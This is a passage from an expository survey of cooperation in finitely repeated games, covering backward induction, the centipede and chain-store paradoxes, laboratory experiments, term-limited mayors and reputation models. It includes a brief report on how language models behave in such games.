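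That can happen even when both players know the length almost exactly. Suppose the game has 100 rounds. Ann knows that it has 99 or 100, and Ben knows that it has 100 or 101. Ben thinks it might have 101, in which case Ann would think it had 101 or 102. If it had 102, Ben would think it had 102 or 103, and so on. So although both know that the game will end by round 101, no upper limit on its length is common knowledge.

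Neyman proved in 1999 that a tiny departure of this kind can restore cooperation. In his games, the players always know the length to within one round. With probability 1 − ε, where ε can be very small, they know it exactly, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on to a depth of ε times the number of rounds. If ε is 1 percent and the game has 1,000 rounds, that makes ten layers of knowledge about knowledge, while reasoning back from round 1,000 to round one takes about a thousand. Such games have Nash equilibria with average payoffs close to those of steady cooperation, or of any other outcome the folk theorem allows. Cheating throughout remains an equilibrium too, so cooperation is not guaranteed.

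### Something left to lose at the end

The argument also fails if the last round has both a better and a worse equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben have a third move, to quarrel. If both quarrel, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium of the stage game, and mutual quarrelling is now another, because a player who expects the other to quarrel gets −2 by quarrelling too and −3 by doing anything else.

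This is enough to support cooperation in a game of only two rounds. Ann and Ben agree to cooperate in round one and cheat in round two. If either cheats in round one, both will quarrel in round two instead. A player who keeps the agreement gets 3 + 1 = 4, while one who cheats in round one gets 5 − 2 = 3. The threat is credible because neither player can gain by refusing to quarrel when the other quarrels. In a game of a hundred rounds, the same threat can support 99 rounds of cooperation.

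Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that under weak conditions a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any that the folk theorem allows. Their main condition was that every player have two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, and so something to lose at the end. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that a weaker condition works. One player with two equilibrium payoffs may be enough, because the others can use the difference to control what that player does near the end. That may give a second player something to lose, then a third, until every player can be threatened. This process can't start in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has more than one equilibrium payoff.

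Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed end date. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoît and Krishna describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and gradually falls towards one half. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual cheating, 5 from cheating a cooperator and −3 from cooperating with a cheater. Cheating a cooperator therefore yields 3 more than cooperating. Once the chance of another round is near one half, all future cooperation is worth only about 2, so from some date on nobody will cooperate. That date acts as a last round, and cooperation unravels back to the start. If cheating a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, the gain is only 2, and cooperation can survive.

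### Players who settle for nearly the best

Even with a known end, the gain from cheating at the last moment may be too small to matter. Suppose Ann and Ben both play grim trigger for 100 rounds and get 300 each. Ann could get 302 by cheating in round 100, a gain of 0.02 per round. John Nash made this point in 1950, in his comments on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment. He agreed that cheating throughout was the real equilibrium, but added that trigger strategies "are very nearly at equilibrium" (quoted in Skyrms 2022, *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow*).

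Roy Radner made this idea precise in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can raise their average payoff by more than ε by changing only their own plan. Radner applied this to cartels, in which firms jointly restrict output to keep prices high. If an industry lasts a long time relative to its number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given length of time. In a short-lived industry with many firms, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

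One objection is that a gain can be trivial when averaged over the whole game but large in the round when a player can take it. In round 100, Ann chooses between 3 and 5, which is a big difference. Radner also considered a stricter version, in which players must be within ε of the best they can do over the rounds that remain. If they overlook gains of up to 0.1 per round, they can agree to cooperate for 81 rounds and cheat for the last 19. The most that either can gain is 2, by cheating in round 81, and this averages exactly 0.1 over the 20 rounds that remain. Benoît and Krishna also point out that a small average can add up to a large total. Someone who overlooks 0.02 per round in a game of 1,000 rounds gives up as much as 20 points.

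*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) replaces grim trigger with a punishment that can end. The first time a player cheats, both players cheat for a spell and then return to cooperation, but they never forgive a second cheat. The spell must be long enough to wipe out the cheater's gain, yet end early enough for the victim to prefer renewed cooperation to cheating in turn. With the payoffs used here and no discounting, one round of punishment wipes out the gain, and at least two rounds must remain after it. In a ten-round game, the players can therefore forgive a cheat in round seven but not one in round eight. If they differ in patience or in how much they gain by cheating, the length of the punishment can depend on who cheated.

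### Players who cannot count to the end

In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985), Neyman still assumed that players want the highest possible payoff but limited the strategies they can use. Each player picks a machine with a limited number of internal states to play the game. The machine's current state determines its move, and that state and the other player's move together determine its next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for cheating.

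A machine that cheats for the first time in round 100 needs many more states. As long as its partner cooperates, its next state depends only on its current one, so if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same moves forever. To cooperate 99 times and then cheat, it therefore needs 100 different states. A machine with 99 states can delay its first cheating until round 99 at the latest. Against grim trigger, it would then gain 2 in round 99 and lose 2 in round 100, for no net profit. So if neither player can use more than 99 states, mutual grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium of the hundred-round game.

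Neyman proved a much stronger result, which also covers players who can count to the last round. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both limits on the number of states lie between the k-th root of T and T to the power k, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, shows that once the permitted number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the limit no longer matters and players in the prisoner's dilemma again cheat in every round.

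It matters that the players pick their machines before the game starts. Skyrms points out that if they can reconsider during the game, they will still cheat at the end, though they may cooperate earlier.

### Small doubts about later moves

Rosenthal questioned whether anyone treats other people's rationality as certain. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sum of money and letting a very sensible stranger decide what both of them would get. The stranger could either leave both with nothing or take $1 and give the chooser $1 million. A rational stranger would take the dollar, yet the people he asked always said they would accept some sum below $1 million to avoid the risk.

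In a long game, such doubts can build up. Rosenthal illustrated this with a longer centipede game in which both players expect mistakes to be more common when the resulting loss is smaller. At the last move, the player gets 1 more by stopping than by continuing, and Rosenthal assumed a 0.9 probability of stopping. One move earlier, the other player gets 8 by stopping and can expect 7.3 by continuing. The advantage of stopping is only 0.7, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. At the move before that, it is about 0.64. At the earliest moves, both players are certain to continue.

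The same effect can make the chain store's threat credible. A rival should stay out if the chance of a fight is above one half. If the last rival is slightly unsure how the chain will respond, fighting in town 19 costs the chain a little less than it otherwise would, so a fight there becomes more likely. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town. Rosenthal concluded that a large share of the rivals would stay out. Economists have also modelled such doubts as uncertainty about the type of player one faces, which is the basis of the theory of reputation.

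### What to believe after a surprise

The most contested premise concerns moves that nobody will ever make if the argument is right. Trockel imagines that the first seven rivals trust the argument and enter, and the chain fights all seven. Should the eighth rival still trust it? If he and the next eight stay out, fighting will have been a rational plan, because the chain earns 9 × 5 = 45 even if it gets nothing in the last four towns, and it would have earned only 40 by accepting every entry.

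Something similar can happen in three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ben cheats in round one, as backward induction implies he should, but Ann cooperates. He might suspect that she is playing tit for tat. If she is, cooperating in round two will get him 1 less in that round, but he can then cheat in round three and get 5 instead of 1. If she means to cheat from now on, he will only lose the 1. Cooperating is worth it if he thinks the chance of tit for tat is at least 1/4. A perfectly rational Ann who foresees this has a reason to cooperate in round one. She gets 0 then, 5 in round two by cheating while he cooperates, and 1 in round three, for a total of 6 instead of 3. Backward induction rules this out only by assuming that Ben will keep expecting a rational Ann to cheat, whatever he has seen her do.

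Several philosophers and economists attacked this assumption in the late 1980s, among them Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). In *Backward induction in games* (2000), Rabinowicz summarizes their objection that the argument's assumptions are implausible, if not incoherent.

Sugden's later survey uses the centipede game to explain the difficulty. To decide that stopping is better, Ann has to ask what Ben would do if she continued. But if her rationality is common knowledge, and rationality requires her to stop, then she can't continue, and the question has no answer. If Ben instead only believes that she is rational, however firmly, he can conclude that she is irrational when she continues, and Sugden sees nothing irrational in that. Ben should then continue too if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that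 she will throw away £1 at her last move. The backward induction argument therefore works only if his estimate is no higher than that. This is an assumption about how *irrational* people behave, which the premises about rational players don't support.

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann defended backward induction with a theorem about games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. If the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start, they will reach the backward induction outcome. Aumann counted players as rational only if they would not knowingly pass up a better plan at any point in the game, including points they knew the game would never reach. Much of the criticism was about including those unreached points.

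In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann called the objection about surprises unsound, then showed that the argument for stopping at the first move of the centipede game does not need the disputed requirement. It is enough for players to have common knowledge that everyone chooses rationally at the moves they actually reach, so the argument does not depend on what anyone would do after a surprise. Suppose that, under this condition, the game could get as far as Ben's move but no further. Ann would then know that Ben was going to stop and that continuing would lose her £1. She would stop first, so the game could not reach Ben's move. The same reasoning rules out every later stopping point, leaving only the first move.

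Aumann's proof is valid, but it shows only what follows if rationality is common knowledge. Sugden agrees that Ann would then have to stop, but he denies that game theorists may simply assume such knowledge, since two people can face the centipede game without it. Binmore maintains that rational players need not follow backward induction once someone has departed from it. This is compatible with Aumann's theorem, which concerns what players know before the first move. Aumann stressed that "knowledge" here means absolute certainty, and that believing something with probability 1 is not enough. Real players are rarely that certain of each other, and in Sugden's version of the game, a 10 percent chance that Ben will continue is enough to make risking the first pound worthwhile for Ann.

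## How people behave as a known end approaches

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher's hundred-round game at RAND, in January 1950, was the first test of the argument that a known end destroys cooperation. According to TOTM's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players were the economists Armen Alchian and John Williams. Their payoffs were in cents, and they favoured Williams:

| Alchian | Williams | Alchian gets | Williams gets | Rounds |
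|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.5 | 1 | 60 |
| cheats | cooperates | 1 | −1 | 18 |
| cooperates | cheats | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| cheats | cheats | 0 | 0.5 | 14 |

Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) gives the payoffs and the two men's earnings. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together these figures determine the last column.

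Backward induction predicts a hundred rounds of mutual cheating, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar, respectively.

Both men kept a log of comments. Alchian resented earning less than Williams and occasionally cheated, and Williams usually cheated back in the next round. Both also worried about the last few rounds. They cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98, then Alchian cheated in round 99 and both cheated in round 100, so cooperation unraveled from the end by only two rounds.

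Flood and Dresher concluded that players don't tend towards the equilibrium and are more likely to split the difference. Nash objected that they had run one long game, not a hundred separate trials. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through, so he expected the players to behave as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". The last two rounds fit that expectation well. He was surprised by how much money the players had failed to earn in the other 98. Flood and Dresher published his comments and kept their own interpretation.

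Alchian and Williams were only one pair and played only one game, so their play can't show whether people learn to reason backwards from the end. They might have cheated earlier in a second game. To find out, an experimenter has to let people play the game to the end many times, with a new partner each time.

### Two experiments that disagreed

Reinhard Selten, who had devised the chain store paradox, published such an experiment with Rolf Stoecker in 1986. Their participants played a series of ten-round games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) that as participants gained experience, the point after which both players cheated for good came earlier. Selten and Stoecker took this as a sign that people were learning backward induction. But Embrey and colleagues note that Selten and Stoecker thought the process might slow down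 and leave some cooperation in place, and that they had tested only one set of payoffs.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also used ten-round games but found the opposite. On average, the first cheat came in round 1.5 of people's first game and round 5.5 of their last. Cooperation in round one rose from 36 to 86 percent. These players seemed to be learning that cooperation was profitable.

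Embrey and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by going back to the raw data. They found seven published experiments in which people played a game of known length more than once, and obtained the data for five of them, with 340 participants in all. Besides Andreoni and Miller's, these were the experiments of Dal Bó, of Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), of Cooper and colleagues (1996), and of Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*. The table shows how behaviour changed between people's first and last games in six versions of the game:

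| Experiment | Rounds | g | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in last round | Average round of first cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 4 | 1.17 | 44% → 32% | 25% → 8% | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 4.00 | 43% → 67% | 23% → 3% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 0.67 | 50% → 87% | 30% → 23% | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.67 | 36% → 86% | 14% → 0% | 1.5 → 5.5 |
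| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33 | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.44 | 60% → 67% | 20% → 27% | 4.6 → 5.5 |

In short games, people learned to cheat from the start. In games of eight or ten rounds, they learned to cooperate at the start and, in most cases, to cheat at the end. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, which could explain why people cooperate more in longer games even if everyone reasoned equally well. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people can't reason back from the last round through so many rounds.

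### What a longer game changes

Embrey and colleagues separated these two explanations with the measure of trust used earlier for open-ended games. Ann and Ben again choose between grim trigger and always cheating, but now they play exactly H rounds and don't discount. In the rescaled payoffs, mutual grim trigger is therefore worth H to each of them instead of 1/(1 − δ). Nothing else in the calculation changes, so the least belief that will do is

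p* = ℓ/((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Rounds (H) | Calculation | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5/(1 + 0.5 − 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5/(3 + 0.5 − 1) | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5/(9 + 0.5 − 1) | about 0.06 |

In a two-round game, cooperating is worth trying only if Ann is certain that Ben will reciprocate. In a ten-round game, a 6 percent chance that he will is enough, because a longer game raises what she can gain but not what she risks.

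These are the same values as for open-ended games that last two, four or ten rounds on average. They match because δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of rounds after the first in an open-ended game, and H − 1 is the number in a game of fixed length.

With a known end, however, grim trigger is never Ann's best plan, because she would do better to follow it until the last round and then cheat. If H = 4 and Ben plays grim trigger to the end, that plan earns her 14 in the original payoffs instead of 12, and she would need only a 1 in 7 chance that he is cooperative. So p* is a rough index of how risky it is to start cooperating, and not a condition for equilibrium.

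In the five experiments, p* alone predicted people's first moves about as well as g, ℓ and H together. But p* was almost always low when the game was long, so the experiments couldn't show whether length also affected first moves other than through p*.

### Two payoff tables and two lengths

For their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues recruited students at New York University and gave them one of two payoff tables. In both, mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual cheating 39. In the easy table, a player got 63 for cheating a cooperator and 22 for being cheated, so g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42. In the difficult table, these payoffs were 87 and 5, so g = 3 and ℓ = 2.83. Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and the students knew the length in advance. Each student played 20 or 30 games under one combination of payoffs and length. Partners were chosen at random for each game.

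| Payoffs and length | p* | Cooperated in round one, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

The key comparison is between the two middle rows. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that p* would be the same in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. If people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. In the first fifteen games, people cooperated in the first round equally often in both versions. A gap of 12 percentage points appeared in later games, but it was not statistically significant. With only three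 sessions for each combination, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of length itself. It does show that most of the effect comes from what cooperation is worth compared with the risk of trying it.

### Learning when to cheat

None of this explains why the first cheat moved earlier in Selten and Stoecker's experiment but later in Andreoni and Miller's. To explain the difference, Embrey and colleagues looked at the kind of plan people settle on.

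A *threshold strategy* with threshold m cooperates before round m and cheats from round m on. If anyone cheats sooner, it cheats from the next round to the end. With m = 1 it always cheats, and with m above H it is grim trigger. Ann's best reply to any threshold of Ben's above 1 is a threshold one round earlier. Suppose they play eight rounds and Ben's threshold is 8. Ann gets 22 if her threshold is also 8, 21 if she never cheats first, and 18 + 5 + 1 = 24 if she cheats from round seven. Ben would then want to cheat from round six, and so on back to the first round, as in the backward induction argument.

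But people don't begin with threshold strategies. In the older experiments with games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players made moves that fitted any threshold in their first game. The others cheated once or twice, went back to cooperating, and perhaps cheated again. By the last game, at least three quarters of players fitted a threshold in all but one version of those games. In the easy eight-round game that Embrey and colleagues ran, the share rose from 57 to 89 percent. It rose in every experiment they examined with games of four or more rounds.

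This change can make different averages seem to conflict. Suppose that in her first game Ann cheats in round two, then cooperates from round three to round eight. Many games later, she cooperates for six rounds and cheats in the last two. Her first cheat has moved from round two to round seven, so she seems to have become more cooperative. But her last act of cooperation has moved from round eight to round six, so by that measure she is learning to cheat earlier.

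Early on in the easy eight-round game, the average round of the first cheat moved later, while the average round of the last cooperation moved earlier. Among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the first cheat also moved earlier, and the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games. Selten and Stoecker had tracked when cooperation ended for good, and Andreoni and Miller had tracked when somebody first cheated, so players in the two studies may well have been learning the same thing.

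The length of an experiment also affects what researchers conclude from it. In the easy eight-round game, people cooperated in 48 percent of all rounds in their first game, 61 percent in their eighth and 52 percent in their thirtieth. A researcher who stopped after eight games would report that people learn to cooperate, and would miss the later decline.

A longer game helps at first because it makes cooperation worth trying. Cooperation still fell to 3 or 4 percent in the last round in both versions of the easy game. Once most people cheat in round eight, people gain by cheating in round seven, and later in round six. Cheating spreads to earlier rounds so slowly that it had not reached round one after thirty games.

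### Would cooperation vanish in the end?

To see what would happen with more practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. In the model, players start with beliefs about which strategies others use, revise them after every game, and tend to choose strategies that do well against the ones they expect. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 percent after a thousand games, though it was slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon dropped below 10 percent.

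The payoffs explain most of that difference. When the researchers gave the difficult payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than fifty games. With the easy payoffs, players earned nearly the same amount at many different thresholds, so a player who cheated a round or two later than was best lost very little and had little reason to change. In the difficult eight-round game, cheating from the first round was the most profitable plan from the first game to the last.

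Friedman and Oprea had already found an example of how little players can lose by waiting to cheat. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60-second periods. In one version, players could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment and saw each other's switches at once. In another they could change their moves only eight times, and in a third they chose once. The payoffs for a whole minute were the same in all three. Once behaviour settled, after the first 12 of 32 periods, both players cooperated nearly 80 percent of the time in continuous play, about 30 percent with eight rounds, and never when they chose only once.

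Friedman and Oprea then divided the minute into 2 to 60 rounds. Cooperation rose steadily as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the level in continuous play. Yet everyone could see the clock running down, and reasoning backward from the end takes far more steps with 60 rounds than with eight.

The explanation draws on Roy Radner's idea that people settle for nearly the best payoff. Suppose Ann plans to cooperate until the last round, whatever Ben's threshold is. In the running example, she earns at most 3 points less than she would with the best reply to him, because he cheats her in one round and she misses the chance to cheat him one round earlier. If she cheats in round one and he would have kept cooperating, she loses about 2 points in every round that follows. A loss of 3 points is large in a two-round game, but it is only 0.05 points per round in a sixty-round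 game, where cheating too soon can lose her more than a hundred points in total.

### The same length with a random end

Raising the chance of another round also makes a game longer on average, so the effect of a game's length is easy to confuse with the effect of a fixed end. Dal Bó separated the two in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played games of exactly four rounds. In the others' games, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round, giving a 3/4 chance of another, so these games also lasted four rounds on average. With the payoffs he used, p* was about a third in both cases.

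| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

These figures leave out the first three games, in which people were still learning. In the last round of the fixed games, people cooperated about as often as in a game played once (10 percent). They also cooperated less in round one than people in games with a random end, which suggests that they anticipated the end. With two rounds, the gap in round one was larger, at 31 percent with a random end and 13 percent with a fixed one.

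Overestimating the length of the games probably doesn't explain why participants cooperated more when a die decided whether play continued. In a separate experiment by Dal Bó, 93 percent of people guessed the average length correctly or too low. The gap in cooperation between the two kinds of game grew with practice. Over ten games of four fixed rounds, cooperation fell from 32 to 21 percent, but it showed no such decline when each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another.

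So a known end harms cooperation in a way that p* doesn't capture, but it doesn't cancel all the benefit of repetition. People who knew they would play exactly four rounds were still more than three times as likely to cooperate in the first round as people who would play only once.

### Who cooperates when nothing follows

The fall in cooperation near the end has two possible causes. People may have been cooperating only to benefit in later rounds. Or they may like to return favours but expect the other player to stop cooperating, so they stop first to avoid being cheated.

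Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012) found a way to tell these motives apart. In their game, players moved one after the other and could make one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. A second mover who knows that the first has cooperated doesn't have to guess the other player's choice, so if she cooperates only when more rounds will follow, her motive is strategic. Embrey and colleagues cite this experiment, and a later one by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, as evidence that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

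A minority of players cooperate even at the end. Andreoni and Miller wrote of "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, about a quarter of the players still cooperated in the last round of their last game. Friedman and Oprea point out that cooperation in that experiment declined gradually over the rounds, whereas the standard theory of reputation predicts a sudden drop.

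An afternoon in a laboratory is too short to show whether such people can stop the unraveling, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran an online experiment for a month. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* reports on 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. For several days, the typical first cheat came earlier and earlier, much as Selten and Stoecker would have expected, but after about a week its timing settled. Around 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until their partner cheated, even though this cost them money.

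A minority of this size could halt the process. Suppose 60 percent of Ann's possible partners cheat from round seven of a ten-round game, and the other 40 percent never cheat first but retaliate if she does. She can cheat in round six, just before the majority does, or wait until round ten to cheat.

| | Partner cheats from round seven | Partner never cheats first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cheats from round six | 24 | 24 | 24 |
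| Ann cheats only in round ten | 21 | 32 | 25.4 |

Even someone who cares only about money earns more by continuing to cooperate. With these numbers, that is true whenever more than 3 in 11 partners are steadfast. Mao and colleagues used a learning model and similarly predicted that enough resilient cooperators could permanently stop cooperation from unraveling.

Embrey and colleagues are less sure. When they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unraveled only slightly faster. The month-long experiment is stronger evidence on this point because participants actually played hundreds of games that the simulations could only extrapolate. But those participants had agreed to come back every weekday for a month, and may have been unusually dependable.

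Language models vary even more than people do in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models that were told the number of rounds. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. The figures for the most capable models are rough because each was run only once per condition and only against fixed strategies, and newer models have since been released. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) put five small models through ten-round games with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation broke down less neatly than it does among people, as the models switched back and forth instead of settling on a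 threshold. Adding players instructed to keep cooperating, in imitation of the resilient minority, made the others more cooperative only among models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Mayors in their last term

Outside the laboratory, few relationships have an end date that everyone knows, and people who face one usually differ in other ways from people who don't. Term limits come close to a natural experiment. A mayor who can't run again has less to lose if voters find out that money is missing than a mayor who can.

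*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) compares Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election with those who couldn't. Brazil limits mayors to two consecutive terms. Since 2003, the federal government has audited how towns spend federal money, choosing the towns by public lottery, which keeps auditors from picking those where they already suspect theft. Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports to estimate how much money had gone missing in each town. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less than mayors who couldn't. The difference was larger where residents had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption.

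The lottery decided which towns were audited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors have had four more years to learn how to steal. They have also won two elections, so they may be better politicians and perhaps better at stealing. To account for ability, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. To account for experience, they compared them with first-term mayors who had held office before. The difference in corruption remained in both cases. Neither comparison is perfect. For example, sitting on a town council does not give a mayor the same practice as running the town for four years.

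Some US states allow governors one term and others two, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a last term from the effect of experience. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose compared governors in the same term, some of whom could run again and some of whom could not. Under governors who could run again, economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower. Among governors who were barred from running again, those in later terms did better. If experience and selection improve performance, a simple comparison of governors' first and second terms will understate the harm done by a last term.

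Some second-term Brazilian mayors still have a political future, because they can run for another office or return after sitting out a term. This should also make the measured gap smaller than the effect of a true last round.

First-term mayors stole less than second-term mayors, although strict backward induction predicts that they would steal just as much. If voters know that every mayor will steal in the second term, they gain nothing by re-electing an honest one, so a first-term mayor gains nothing by being honest. The first-term mayors' restraint makes sense if voters think some politicians are more honest than others and use the first term to judge which kind they have.

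## Reputation: how it delays cheating and how it runs out

A mayor gains by looking honest only if voters are unsure what kind of person they elected. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines a player's reputation as what the opponents believe about that player's *type*, a lasting trait that others can't observe directly. Most models have two types: an ordinary type, who does whatever benefits them most, and a *commitment type*, who follows one fixed rule whether or not it benefits them.

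Ann trusts Ben when she risks a loss by cooperating with him. She may trust him because of his reputation, but she could also trust him knowing that he is selfish, if she thinks he is playing grim trigger. A reputation also differs from a threat between partners who know each other. Under grim trigger, Ben stops cooperating after Ann cheats because he had planned to, even if he learns nothing new about her. When Ann has a reputation to lose, her cheating changes what he believes about her, and he stops cooperating because of what he now expects her to do.

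If everyone already knows a player's type, the player has no reputation to protect. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, makes this point about the chain store in Selten's original game.

### A small chance of tit for tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the known last round but assumed Ben thinks there is a small probability q that Ann can play only tit for tat, and that otherwise she is an ordinary player with the usual payoffs. They proved that even an ordinary Ann will then play tit for tat until a certain number of rounds remain.

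The proof uses the rescaled payoffs (0 for mutual cheating, 1 for mutual cooperation), without discounting. A player who cheats a cooperator gets *a*, and the cooperator gets *b*. In the running example, *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5. The number of rounds left, including the current one, is *n*.

1. Once it is common knowledge that Ann is ordinary, backward induction applies. Both cheat to the end and get 0 from then on.
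2. If Ben cheated in the last round, an ordinary Ann cheats in this one. Tit for tat would do the same, so cooperating would give her away and bring her 0 afterwards. Cheating also pays more today.
3. If Ben cooperated in the last round, he can go on cooperating until Ann cheats, and then cheat forever. This brings him n if she plays tit for tat. If she is ordinary it brings him b at worst, because she can cheat him only once. On average he gets at least qn + b.
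4. If Ben cheated in the last round, he can make peace by cooperating now. Ann will cheat him this time, so he gets b, and after that he is in the position of step 3 with one round fewer. He gets at least q(n − 1) + 2b.
5. An ordinary Ann can also copy Ben's moves, and Ben does no worse if she does. Someone who plays tit for tat never falls behind by more than one betrayal, so her total is at most a − b below his. She can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
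6. Suppose Ben has just cooperated and an ordinary Ann considers cheating. She would get at most a today and 0 afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets at least b today and, by step 5, at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a afterwards. Cooperating is better if b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a, which means

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With q = 0.1, the right side is (4 + 2 + 0.2)/0.1 = 62. As long as more than 62 rounds remain, an ordinary Ann behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Ben learns nothing from her moves and still thinks she is probably ordinary.

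| q | (2a − 4b + 2q)/q | Rounds in which Ann is sure to play tit for tat, out of 100 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 86 | 986 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 38 | 938 |
| 0.01 | 602 | none | 398 |

The formula does not include the total length of the game, so extending a game from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds 900 rounds in which Ann is sure to play tit for tat.

Ben might still cheat early on, but each time he does, Ann cheats back and he ends up worse off. Kreps and colleagues used this to cap the number of rounds in which anyone cheats. The cap is higher than 62, but it doesn't depend on the length of the game either. They also showed that if an equilibrium includes cheating with more than 63 rounds left, another equilibrium without that cheating is better for the players. So in the best equilibria, both players cooperate in every round until 63 remain.

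Sixty-two is a limit on how early an ordinary Ann might abandon tit for tat, and she may well wait much longer. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. If a = 1.5, b = −1 and Ben is certain that Ann plays tit for tat, the proof guarantees cooperation only until ten rounds remain, although Ben would cheat only in the last one. The bound is little help with the ten-round games common in laboratories. With the payoffs used here, it falls below ten only if q is above three quarters.

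Ann and Ben can cooperate until near the end even if Ben knows that Ann is ordinary, provided she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit for tat in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he gains from it too. The same can happen if she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does. In general, they can cooperate until near the end as long as it isn't common knowledge that Ann is ordinary.

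A different kind of doubt sustains cooperation less reliably. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but there are others in which cooperation doesn't last. Both players must also be in doubt about each other. If everyone knows that Ann has the usual payoffs, she will cheat in the last round. Ben will then cheat in that round to avoid being cheated, even if he prefers mutual cooperation, and cooperation unravels as before.

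### The chain store again

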